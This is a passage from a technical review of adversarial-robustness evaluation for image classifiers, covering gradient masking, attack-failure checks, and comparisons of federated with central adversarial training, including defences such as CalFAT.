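If the gap $g$ is 5, then $p$ is 0.0067. The gradient is small, but FGSM and PGD use only its sign, so they move the image as far as they would with a large gradient. If the gap is 500, $p$ is about $7\times10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds $p$ to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so FGSM returns the clean image and PGD stays at its random starting point.

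Multiplying every logit by 100 has this effect on cross-entropy, as described earlier, but it leaves every adversarial example in place, and other attacks can still find them. DeepFool's formula cancels the factor. In the earlier linear example, the score becomes 100 and the length of the weight vector becomes 500, so the distance to the boundary is still 0.20. The original Carlini-Wagner attack also uses logits, and its search can find the smaller constant $c$ it needs (0.0008 in that example instead of 0.08).

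Defensive distillation produced large logits less directly. The defender trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant, the temperature $T$, before they become probabilities. The defender then uses those probabilities as labels to train a second network, again dividing by $T$, and removes the division when the second network is in use. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense mitigated FGSM examples as well as those from the attack on which its inventors first tested it.

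*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the apparent protection from distillation came from unusually large logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them roughly 100 times larger, and they stay large when the division stops. On MNIST, the absolute values of the distilled network's ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. An earlier attack that changes as few pixels as possible succeeded on only 0.45% of attempts against the distilled network.

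Carlini and Wagner changed that attack to use the gradients of the probabilities and divided the logits by $T$ when calculating them. With these changes and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack reached its chosen target class on 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of attempts against an ordinary network. They warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, but the results give no sign that distillation helps.

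Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then introduced their L2 attack along with two others, each for a different measure of distance, and all three succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. They also showed that an attacker can break distillation by transfer, making high-confidence adversarial examples on one network and using them against another.

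Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later isolated the effect of the loss function by running APGD on 100 images against a distilled network. The network's accuracy was 99% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.

The DLR loss can also fail, so a tester who uses only one loss can be misled whichever one they choose. Pintor and colleagues also tested a network with an extra class for rejecting suspicious inputs. APGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The network gives nearly equal scores to all the classes for unfamiliar inputs, which makes the denominator in the DLR loss extremely small and the loss no longer useful.

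### Some defences have no usable gradient at all

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack they had designed for the encoding, with pixel changes limited to 0.031.

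Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when computing the model's output but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they report for adversarial training without the encoding. The defence had made the model less robust, probably because the network had been trained against the weaker attack.

A similar mistake involved DeepFool. One defence compresses images with JPEG before classification. Its developers could not calculate gradients through the compression, so they ran DeepFool on the undefended network and passed the resulting images to the defended one. Pintor and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the defence applied to a network that had an extra layer to obscure its gradients, and the network kept 74% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1% when they used approximate gradients and set PGD to make the errors as confident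 as possible. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary between classes, so even a small difference between two networks can undo the errors it causes.

### Randomised models require averaged gradients

Some defences change the network or the image at random for every prediction. A gradient calculated from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore attack the average loss over the random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ stands for one draw and $f(t(x))$ for the resulting output, then

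$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker calculates the gradient $k$ times at the same image, with new randomness each time, and takes one step along the average.

Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.2, and randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. One sample has the correct sign only about 58% of the time. The average of ten samples has the correct sign about 74% of the time, and the average of 100 about 98%, but each step then requires computing 10 or 100 times as many gradients.

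Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, by averaging gradients over ten samples at each step. The defence's inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. The new attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Averaging was not the only change, because Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical problem that made the gradients explode.

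Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its inventors had tried attacking several fixed arrangements at once, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on the full range of arrangements as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by sampling random arrangements, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times they tested it, so a chance choice of size and position cannot explain the result.

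Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random draw and attacking the resulting deterministic model first. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is blocking it. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), papers on randomised defences must now check that masked gradients do not explain their results. Federated studies that add noise at test time need the same check.

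Averaging the loss can strengthen an attack even if the model has no randomness. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its loss very jagged. Its accuracy under attack was 67% in the original evaluation, but fell to 9% when they averaged the loss over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, increased the number of steps and kept the best result from each run.

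### A model can be robust in one norm and not in another

A model can also pass one test and fail another with perfectly good gradients, if the tests use different norms. In the earlier linear example, the weights were $(3,-4)$ and the score was 1. Compare that model with one whose weights are $(0,-6)$ and whose score is also 1:

| Weights | Smallest L-infinity change that causes an error | Smallest L2 change that causes an error |
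|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| (0, −6) | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/6 = 0.167 |

The model with weights $(0,-6)$ is more robust to L-infinity attacks than the model with weights $(3,-4)$, but less robust to L2 attacks. L-infinity PGD with a limit of 0.15 breaks only the $(3,-4)$ model, while Carlini-Wagner with an L2 limit of 0.18 breaks only the $(0,-6)$ model. An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel by the full limit, so it is more effective against a model that spreads its weights over many pixels. An L2 attacker has to divide a fixed length among the pixels, so it is most effective against a model that depends heavily on a few.

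Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, but noted that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness in other norms. Low accuracy under an L2 attack is therefore not evidence that such a model's L-infinity score is wrong. A test for gradient masking needs to compare attacks that use the same norm and perturbation limit. Carlini and colleagues likewise hold that an attack refutes a defence's claims only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model, although they consider attacks outside it useful for learning the defence's limits.

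### Malicious clients can make a federated model look robust

Zizzo and colleagues showed that malicious clients in federated learning can deliberately cause the misjudgement that model builders made by accident in the experiments so far. They attacked Krum, a rule that protects the server from harmful updates by choosing a single client's update instead of averaging. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to the updates nearest to it, and the server adopts the update with the smallest total. This protection relies on malicious updates lying far from honest ones.

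The experiment had 51 clients, 24 of them malicious, which is the most that Krum should withstand. The honest clients did adversarial training. The malicious ones used defensive distillation to produce a model with very large logits, while keeping their updates close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select. Zizzo and colleagues ran this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing:

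| Test of the global model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 88.42% | 77.33% |
| Standard PGD | 81.99% | 67.41% |
| Adversarial examples transferred from another model | 12.64% | 33.74% |
| Attack with rescaled logits | 0.29% | 4.19% |

Rescaling the logits stops the gradient from rounding to zero without changing any of the model's predictions, so the attack can find errors the model already had. The rescaled scores are averages over later training rounds, whereas the others may come from the best round, but this difference could not plausibly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

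Testing with standard PGD would not have revealed the malicious clients to the server operator. Under Krum with only honest clients, accuracy under PGD was 81.82% on MNIST and 70.02% on Fashion-MNIST, almost the same as with malicious clients present. Clean accuracy fell by about nine points on MNIST and eight on Fashion-MNIST, but an operator could easily blame that on difficult data. A loss that ignores the scale of the logits would probably have revealed the model's weakness, as DLR did for the distilled network that Pintor and colleagues tested.

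Krum is vulnerable because it adopts one client's weights whole. If it picks a malicious update, the global model is exactly the one that client built. Zizzo and colleagues found the attack ineffective against trimmed mean and against Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then applies trimmed mean to that set. The masking depends on precise values for many weights at once, and averaging each weight with the honest clients' values destroys that precision.

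Averaging still leaves these rules vulnerable to a different attack, which pushes the average off course. That attack cut trimmed mean's robust accuracy on MNIST roughly in half and lowered Bulyan's from 92.71% to 79.01%. The Bulyan test used only 12 malicious clients because Bulyan tolerates fewer. Zizzo and colleagues report plain federated averaging only with honest clients, so the results do not show how it would fare against the masking attack.

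### Warning signs that an attack has failed

Many of these failures leave traces in the results. Athalye and colleagues listed several, and Carlini and colleagues turned them into recommended checks.

**An iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack.** Since FGSM is PGD with a single full-size step, this result suggests poor settings or misleading gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after every step, and trying a smaller step size if the attack does not make fairly steady progress. A model with catastrophic overfitting passes the comparison between the two attacks, because PGD beats FGSM by a wide margin, but its FGSM score is misleading. This is why Carlini and colleagues say that testers should never use FGSM alone.

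If accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation has no limit, the attack must have missed some errors, because every image then has an error somewhere, as explained earlier. Less extreme results can also be impossible. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no model can have a median robust distance greater than that.

Pintor and colleagues applied this check to six published robust models, using ten images for each. The unlimited attacks failed on two to ten images per model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. This may be too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image has not necessarily missed an error within 8/255. The result is still a good reason to try other losses.

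**A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so white-box access should never be a disadvantage. If examples transferred from another model or found without gradients work better, the gradients are probably misleading. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The corresponding figures for the Krum model on MNIST were 12.64% and 81.99%. RobustBench now flags a model if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do. A cruder check is to try 100,000 random changes within the limit. If any of them causes an error that PGD missed, PGD needs fixing.

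Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

Gradient-free attacks help check whether a white-box result is believable, even when they fall outside the developers' threat model. Some developers object to them on that ground. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of its code, includes this objection from Sabre's developers.

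The developers also replied that iterative attacks would beat single-step ones if they perturbed only correctly classified images. This points to a real counting problem, which also arises with DeepFool. An attack may push a misclassified image into the correct class. If the tester counts misclassified images as errors without attacking them, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images.

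The results in *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data* (Roh and Fang, 2022) are an exception to that rule. Roh and Fang trained a face recognition model across five clients, using FGSM with a random start. When four clients made half of each batch adversarial, accuracy was 30.7% on clean images but 74.1% under FGSM and 66.6% under Square Attack. When some clients had brightened photographs, clean accuracy was as low as 10.4% and accuracy under FGSM was 69.0%.

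The pattern that FGSM adds depends on the true label and can reveal it, so the network may have learned to recognise that pattern. This would not readily explain the high score under Square Attack, so the clean and attacked scores may also come from different test conditions. Square Attack was stronger than FGSM in the run with 30.7% clean accuracy, but weaker in the paper's other runs with unmodified photographs. Roh and Fang did not test with PGD and acknowledge that their attacks were too similar to one another.

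### Checking the attack's progress directly

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that look for problems in the attack's own calculations, so they do not need a second attack for comparison:

| What the tester sees | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Very large logits or a step without a usable gradient | Use logits in the loss, or approximate the gradient |
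| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Noisy gradients | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| The attack finds an error but returns a later, correctly classified image | A fault in the attack's code | Keep the best image found |
| The loss improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too soon | Take more steps or change their size |
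| The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the complete defence |
| An attack without a limit fails | The attack is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The PGD code in four widely used libraries, including Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, returned the image from its final step even when an earlier one had fooled the model. This affected a third of the test images on one defence that randomly transforms images.

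Stopping an attack too soon can make a weak model look robust. One defence combines several dissimilar networks, and its developers tested it with ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the test, the defence's accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100. An adversarially trained model also had 48% accuracy in their tests, but it triggered none of their indicators of attack failure.

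### What a model that passes has not proved

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, because some of the strongest known defences do not satisfy every check and a useless defence could pass them all. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when their indicators detect no fault.

Comparing a white-box attack with a gradient-free one can fail to reveal that the white-box attack is weak if the model is randomised. Gradient-free attacks usually do badly against randomised models, so a white-box attack that ignores the randomness can still outperform them. The model's accuracy then stays high under both attacks, and the white-box attack looks stronger, as expected.

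A defence can also cause a problem that nobody has yet thought to check for. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to design attacks against their own defence, starting from why existing attacks might fail on it. Few seem to do this well. Pintor and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of 13 defences published after the checklist, which found that the reported robustness was too high for all of them.

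For very small networks, a proof can replace these checks. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with PGD and one with FGSM from a random start, and calculated their exact robust accuracy at a limit of 0.1. It was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network, compared with 97.53% measured under PGD, and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, compared with 97.66%. PGD had overestimated robustness by less than one percentage point in both cases. At a limit of 0.3, the exact calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time.

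## Experiments that compare federated with central training

Keeping the data on separate clients does not by itself change the model. Suppose that every client takes part in a round and takes a single gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, before sending its weights back. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss over client $k$'s examples, the server's average is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta\, g_k) \;=\; w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

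Central training on all the clients' examples at once would take exactly the same step. This holds for non-IID data, and also for adversarial training, because every client makes its adversarial examples against the same weights $w_t$. Any difference in robustness must come from clients taking many steps between averages, only some clients taking part in each round, or the two runs using different optimiser settings.

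### Results with evenly divided data

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, trained three networks both centrally and across five clients, which made one pass over their own data per round. Zizzo and colleagues used 51 honest clients with equal shares of the data, all taking part in every round. Both groups used adversarial training and tested with PGD:

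| Dataset | Clients | Clean accuracy, central | Clean accuracy, federated | PGD accuracy, central | PGD accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Network-in-Network) | 5 | 75% | 74.5% | 42% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-9) | 5 | 75% | 75% | 44% | 44% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 5 | 84.5% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| MNIST | 51 | 99.15% | 99.09% | 92.76% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51 | 89.33% | 88.67% | 80.35% | 69.41% |
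| CIFAR-10 | 51 | 75.20% | 70.29% | 38.58% | 35.59% |

With five clients and IID data, federated training did not measurably reduce robustness compared with central training. With 51 clients, it lowered robustness by two or three percentage points on two datasets and by eleven on the third.

The MNIST gap is probably too small to matter, since the same federated set-up scored 92.82% when the server used trimmed mean instead of a plain average. The Fashion-MNIST gap is harder to explain. Drift between the clients' models is an unlikely cause, because the clients sent in their weights after every batch of 64 images. Averaging is probably not the cause either. Averaging 51 such updates resembles training with a batch of 3,264 images, which could slow learning, but Krum, which does no averaging, scored about the same. The remaining possible explanations are differences in optimiser settings or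 length of training between the central and federated runs.

### Handwriting split by writer

Zizzo and colleagues also used FEMNIST, with 3,500 writers as clients and 62 character classes. Three clients trained in each of 2,500 rounds, so the average client took part about twice. Training did not converge if half or all of the images were adversarial from the start. It converged when clients made 10% of their images adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that.

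The resulting federated model had 33.69% accuracy under PGD and 72.28% on clean images, compared with 37.21% and 82.11% for central training. Varying the final proportion of adversarial images between 50% and 90% gave PGD accuracies between 27.68% and 33.69%, so this setting mattered more than the choice between central and federated training. Robustness also varied between writers, and clients with low clean accuracy tended to have low robust accuracy too.

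These scores came from 40-step PGD. When Zizzo and colleagues used 100 steps and 40 restarts, the score of every model trained on FEMNIST fell by a further 10 to 20%. They had expected a smaller drop and had not found the cause. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, a similar change of attack lowered the score by less than four points.

If the losses are in percentage points, the central model's accuracy would fall to between 17% and 27% and the federated model's to between 14% and 24%. These ranges overlap, so the federated model could be more robust. The figures for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also come from PGD with 10 to 40 steps, so they are upper bounds that may be just as loose. A gap of two or three points could disappear or change sign under a stronger attack. The Fashion-MNIST gap is more likely to remain, although PGD with 15 steps of 0.01 is a weak test when the perturbation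 limit is 0.15.

### Comparing models with the same clean accuracy

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, suspected that central models look more robust because they classify more clean images correctly. They divided the data at random among 100 clients, used ten of them per round, and compared the models twice. The first comparison stopped both models when they reached about the same clean accuracy, and the second trained both fully. The attack was ten-step PGD without restarts, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200, a 200-class set of photographs. These are the results for adversarially trained models, with clean accuracy first and PGD accuracy second:

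| Model | Central, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Central, fully trained | Federated, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 81.23 / 23.27 | 80.05 / 36.44 | 89.46 / 46.09 | 81.05 / 39.11 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 73.15 / 20.89 | 72.85 / 25.50 | 76.78 / 28.92 | 72.87 / 24.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet200 | 50.04 / 31.20 | 50.18 / 38.31 | 55.59 / 32.84 | 54.92 / 41.13 |

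On CIFAR-10, the federated models are more robust than central ones at equal clean accuracy but less robust after full training. Early stopping could produce this reversal even if federation has no benefit. The central ResNet-50 gained almost 23 points of robust accuracy after the point where Li and colleagues stopped it, while the federated one gained less than three. The comparison at equal clean accuracy is therefore between a half-trained central model and a federated model that had nearly finished training.

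This explanation fails for ImageNet200, where the fully trained models differ by less than one point in clean accuracy but the federated one is still eight points more robust. However, the federated clients used a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, while the central run used a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. A central run with the clients' settings would show how much of the advantage comes from the optimiser.

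The results for undefended models add little to the comparison. At matched clean accuracy, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 0.01% when trained centrally and 0.05% when federated, or one and five correctly classified test images.

Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of federated models to the divided data and the averaging of updates, but their experiments on those two factors measure transferred attacks. Adversarial examples made on one central ResNet-50 fooled another 91.48% of the time and a federated one 71.94% of the time. Central and federated models evidently make somewhat different errors, which helps against an attacker who lacks the weights, but a white-box attacker does not need the examples to transfer.

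### A recent comparison with AutoAttack

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, compared central adversarial training with two methods that have no server. In both methods, called consensus and diffusion, each participant averages its weights with its neighbours' after every batch. The experiments divided CIFAR-10 at random among 16 participants with batches of 128, and gave the central model a batch of the same total size, 2,048. AutoAttack at 8/255 left these accuracies:

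| Training method | Central | Consensus | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no momentum | 35.89% | 45.16% | 44.46% |
| PGD training with momentum | 39.34% | 42.87% | 41.34% |
| TRADES | 43.47% | 45.54% | 45.39% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against keeping the model's output stable when an image changes.

Splitting the data seems to add nine points in the first row, but only about two in the last. Most of the apparent benefit comes from a weak central baseline. The central model's accuracy rises to 37.32% with a batch size of 1,024 and falls to about 34% with 4,096. Cao and colleagues note that models trained with small batches typically reach about 51%. They also found a much higher training error in the central run at this perturbation limit.

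The theory predicts that training without a server favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, but it assumes a small perturbation limit. At a limit of 8/255, the models trained by diffusion sometimes reached less flat minima than the centrally trained ones and were still more robust, so better optimisation more likely explains their robustness at that limit.

Other recent work also found that federation alone offers no protection. *RobQFL* (2025) trained the same quantum neural network centrally and federally, without a defence, and both versions failed completely at perturbation sizes of 0.2 and above. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a federated defence can make a model nearly as robust as a centrally trained one on IID data, but its tests use transferred adversarial examples,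 so they don't show whether this holds for white-box attacks.

### How label skew weakens adversarial training

Non-IID data reduced accuracy much more in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. They gave each of five clients 92% of the CIFAR-10 images in two classes and 2% of the images in every other class. Accuracy under PGD fell from 42% to 36% on one network and from 44% to 36% on the other, with clean accuracy down about seven points on both. On EMNIST, which they split even more unevenly, accuracy under PGD fell from 72% to 58%, while clean accuracy stayed at 84%.

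**Clients learn different class probabilities.** Chen and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. If cats look the same on every client, and so do dogs, then client $i$ should judge an image $x$ by

$$\log\frac{p_i(\text{cat}\mid x)}{p_i(\text{dog}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{cat})}{p(x\mid \text{dog})} + \log\frac{p_i(\text{cat})}{p_i(\text{dog})}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every client, and the second depends on the client's mix of classes. The second term is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, for a client with nine cats for every dog, and −2.2 for a client with the opposite mix. For an image that looks equally like a cat and a dog, the correct probability of "cat" is therefore 90% on the first client's data and 10% on the second's.

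The local models diverge because each client fits its weights to its own probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the variance between the fitted weights approaches a value above zero as the clients' datasets grow. Collecting more images with the same skew therefore does not make the models converge.

Adversarial training reinforces the drift because each client makes its adversarial examples against its own biased decision boundary and then trains on them. In *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026) describe this as a feedback loop that ordinary training lacks. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that the clients' weights moved further apart as the training attack became stronger. Shah and colleagues compared what the layers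 of two clients' networks had learned and found that the early layers stayed similar while the later layers, near the output, diverged, more so with adversarial training than without it.

Averaging does not remove the bias, because averaging the weights of deep networks only approximates averaging their outputs, and the approximation gets worse the more the networks differ. The bias would cancel if the models were linear and differed only in their constants, such as 2.2 and −2.2. Bias may also remain because the clients chosen for a round can have an unbalanced mix of classes between them.

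A small leftover bias can lower robust accuracy without affecting clean accuracy. In the earlier linear example, the score was 1 and the nearest error was 0.143 away in L-infinity distance. If averaging leaves a bias of −0.5 against the true class, the score falls to 0.5 and the nearest error is 0.071 away. The model still classifies the clean image correctly, but FGSM succeeds at a limit of 0.10. Images of the favoured class move further from the boundary, but this doesn't raise robust accuracy for those that were already safe at 0.10. This effect would fit the EMNIST result.

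Reducing drift does not always restore robustness, though. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested three methods designed to limit drift (FedProx, FedGate and SCAFFOLD) on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All three gave lower robust accuracy than plain federated averaging. They also propose giving more weight to clients whose final layer points in a similar direction to the global model's. They prove that this never increases one measure of drift, but acknowledge that only experiments support the link from lower drift to higher robustness.

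### More local training can reduce robustness

Clients can save communication by making several passes over their data, known as local epochs, before each average. Shah and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five clients and the skewed split:

| Local epochs per round | Rounds | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 50 | 67.1% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 63.8% | 24.5% |
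| Starts high, then falls | 100 | 66.8% | 35.9% |

Raising the number of local epochs from one to 20 lowered robust accuracy by eight points but barely lowered clean accuracy, even though the clients made more passes over their data in total (1,000 instead of 800). Training took a sixteenth of the rounds, and an operator who monitored only clean accuracy would miss the loss of robustness.

The last row is FedDynAT, which Shah and colleagues propose. Clients train for many epochs per round at first, when drift does little harm, and for fewer later. One version starts at 50 epochs and halves the number every five rounds. FedDynAT also penalises each client for changing weights that are important to the other clients. That penalty alone raised accuracy under PGD from 27.8% to 31% at 20 local epochs.

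With many local epochs, robust accuracy rises quickly and then falls, so the result depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar late decline with five clients and non-IID data, compared with central training. A comparison can also change depending on whether it uses the best or the final model. In the first row of Cao and colleagues' AutoAttack results, diffusion beat central training by 8.6 points with the best models, but by 2.9 points with the final models. Zizzo and colleagues report most of their results at the round with the highest PGD accuracy. A server would need its own labelled images or the clients' help to pick that round.

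### Batch normalisation and clients that cannot afford adversarial training

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each internal signal and divide by a stored standard deviation. Federated averaging normally averages these statistics along with the weights. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied clients whose images differ in appearance, such as scanned digits on one client and house numbers on another. Adversarial images also produce different internal statistics from clean ones, even when the two look alike.

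FedRBN keeps batch-normalization statistics local and stores two sets, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Clients that lack the computing power for adversarial training use a weighted average of other clients' adversarial statistics, giving more weight to clients whose clean statistics resemble their own. They hold these adversarial statistics fixed while training on clean images.

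On a collection of five digit datasets, with all 50 clients doing adversarial training, the same trained weights had a PGD accuracy of 52.8% with the clean statistics and 62.0% with the adversarial ones. When only a fifth of the clients did adversarial training, FedRBN still reached 55.8%. The choice of statistics made almost no difference on DomainNet, a harder dataset of photographs, drawings and paintings, where PGD accuracy was 35.5% with one set of statistics and 35.7% with the other.

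The benefit of FedRBN may not extend to label skew, which Hong and colleagues did not design it to handle. Chen and colleagues found it slightly less robust than plain federated PGD training on CIFAR-10 with skewed labels, with 21.33% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 22.47%.

Hong and colleagues also show how much a comparison can depend on the attack. Replacing 100-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered FedRBN's accuracy from 54.5% to 48.3%, and that of plain federated adversarial training from 43.4% to 32.9%. FedRBN stayed ahead, but its lead grew from 11.1 to 15.4 points. That 4.3-point increase is larger than the difference Zizzo and colleagues measured between central and federated training on CIFAR-10.

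### What simulated clients leave out

Shah and colleagues and Li and colleagues each simulated all their clients on a single graphics card, and Cao and colleagues mostly did the same. Such simulations average the weights correctly, but they don't show what happens when clients drop out, mislabel their images or collect different data over time. Most of the images are also only 28 or 32 pixels a side, so the results may not carry over to medical scans or full-size photographs.

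Shah and colleagues, Zizzo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all rely on PGD, the attack the models had trained against, to compare federated with central training. The comparison that uses AutoAttack has no server, no skewed labels and no long local training, so it leaves out the conditions that seem to do the most harm. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that published federated results use different networks, data splits and attack settings, so combining results across papers does not make up for this.

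Simulations may also make federated training look better than it would be in practice, because the experimenter can see all the data and try many settings. Zizzo and colleagues had to search through settings to make FEMNIST training converge, and they warn that such a search is not feasible in every real federation.

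## Federated defences measured with several attacks

Papers on federated defences often report results against several attacks, and a defence's advantage can depend heavily on the attack. CalFAT, which Chen and colleagues designed for clients with skewed labels, and DBFAT, which Zhang and colleagues designed to raise clean and robust accuracy together, have unusually detailed results. Neither defence was tested against DeepFool. The "CW" in Chen and colleagues' results is PGD with the margin loss, run for 20 steps of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues give no separate settings for their CW, but its scores are close enough to PGD's to suggest the same attack.

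### How CalFAT corrects for each client's class mix

A client with many cats and few dogs learns to favour "cat" whenever an image is unclear. CalFAT, short for calibrated federated adversarial training, supplies the client's class mix separately during training, so that the network doesn't have to learn it. Let $\pi_i^y$ be the share of client $i$'s images that belong to class $y$, plus a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for missing classes. The client minimises

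$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(z(\tilde{x}) + \log \pi_i\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an adversarial image, $z$ its logits and softmax the function that turns logits into probabilities. At test time the global model makes its predictions without the correction.

For the earlier client with nine cats for every dog, ordinary training would teach the network to give "cat" a logit 2.2 higher than "dog" on an image that looks equally like both. CalFAT's correction already adds this difference, $\log 0.9 - \log 0.1 = 2.2$, so the network can leave the two logits equal. A client with the opposite mix would also leave them equal, so the two models agree. Chen and colleagues prove that, with CalFAT, the variance between the clients' fitted weights approaches zero as their datasets grow, assuming each class looks the same on every client and the network can represent the classes exactly.

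The experiments also show less drift with CalFAT. Five clients started from the same trained global model, and each made one pass over its own skewed data. The local models' clean accuracy then averaged about 59% with CalFAT and about 21% with the strongest rival method, for which more than half of the scores for individual classes were zero.

CalFAT also changes how clients make adversarial examples, using PGD to maximise the difference between the corrected outputs for the clean and altered images instead of the loss on the true label. This change contributes less to robustness than the corrected training loss. With a Dirichlet concentration of 0.05, accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.35% for the full method, 19.79% without the modified PGD and 16.37% without the corrected training loss.

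With IID data and equally common classes, $\log \pi_i$ is the same for every class. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so CalFAT's correction has no effect. As expected, CalFAT had little advantage on IID data, with 44.68% accuracy under PGD compared with 44.35% for federated TRADES.

### A lead that shrinks under stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment used five clients, a small convolutional network and a concentration of 0.1, which gives very uneven class mixes. All the attacks had a limit of 8/255:

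| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated PGD training | 46.96% | 28.70% | 26.59% | 26.74% | 24.38% | 22.47% |
| CalFAT | 64.69% | 35.03% | 31.50% | 31.12% | 24.69% | 22.91% |
| CalFAT's lead, in points | 17.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

CalFAT's lead over the best rival also shrank under attack on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The lead was 25.7 points on clean images, 10.1 under FGSM and 5.0 under PGD, but only 0.4 under CW and 0.9 under AutoAttack.

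CalFAT classifies many more clean images correctly than plain PGD training, but most of the additional ones seem to lie close to a decision boundary. FGSM misses some of the errors near the boundary and AutoAttack finds nearly all of them, so CalFAT's lead shrinks under AutoAttack. Among correctly classified images, 48% survive AutoAttack with plain PGD training and 35% with CalFAT. On a robustness curve, the two methods would start almost 18 points apart at a limit of zero and nearly meet at 8/255. CalFAT would probably keep part of its lead at smaller limits, such as 2/255 or 4/255, but Chen and colleagues did not test those.

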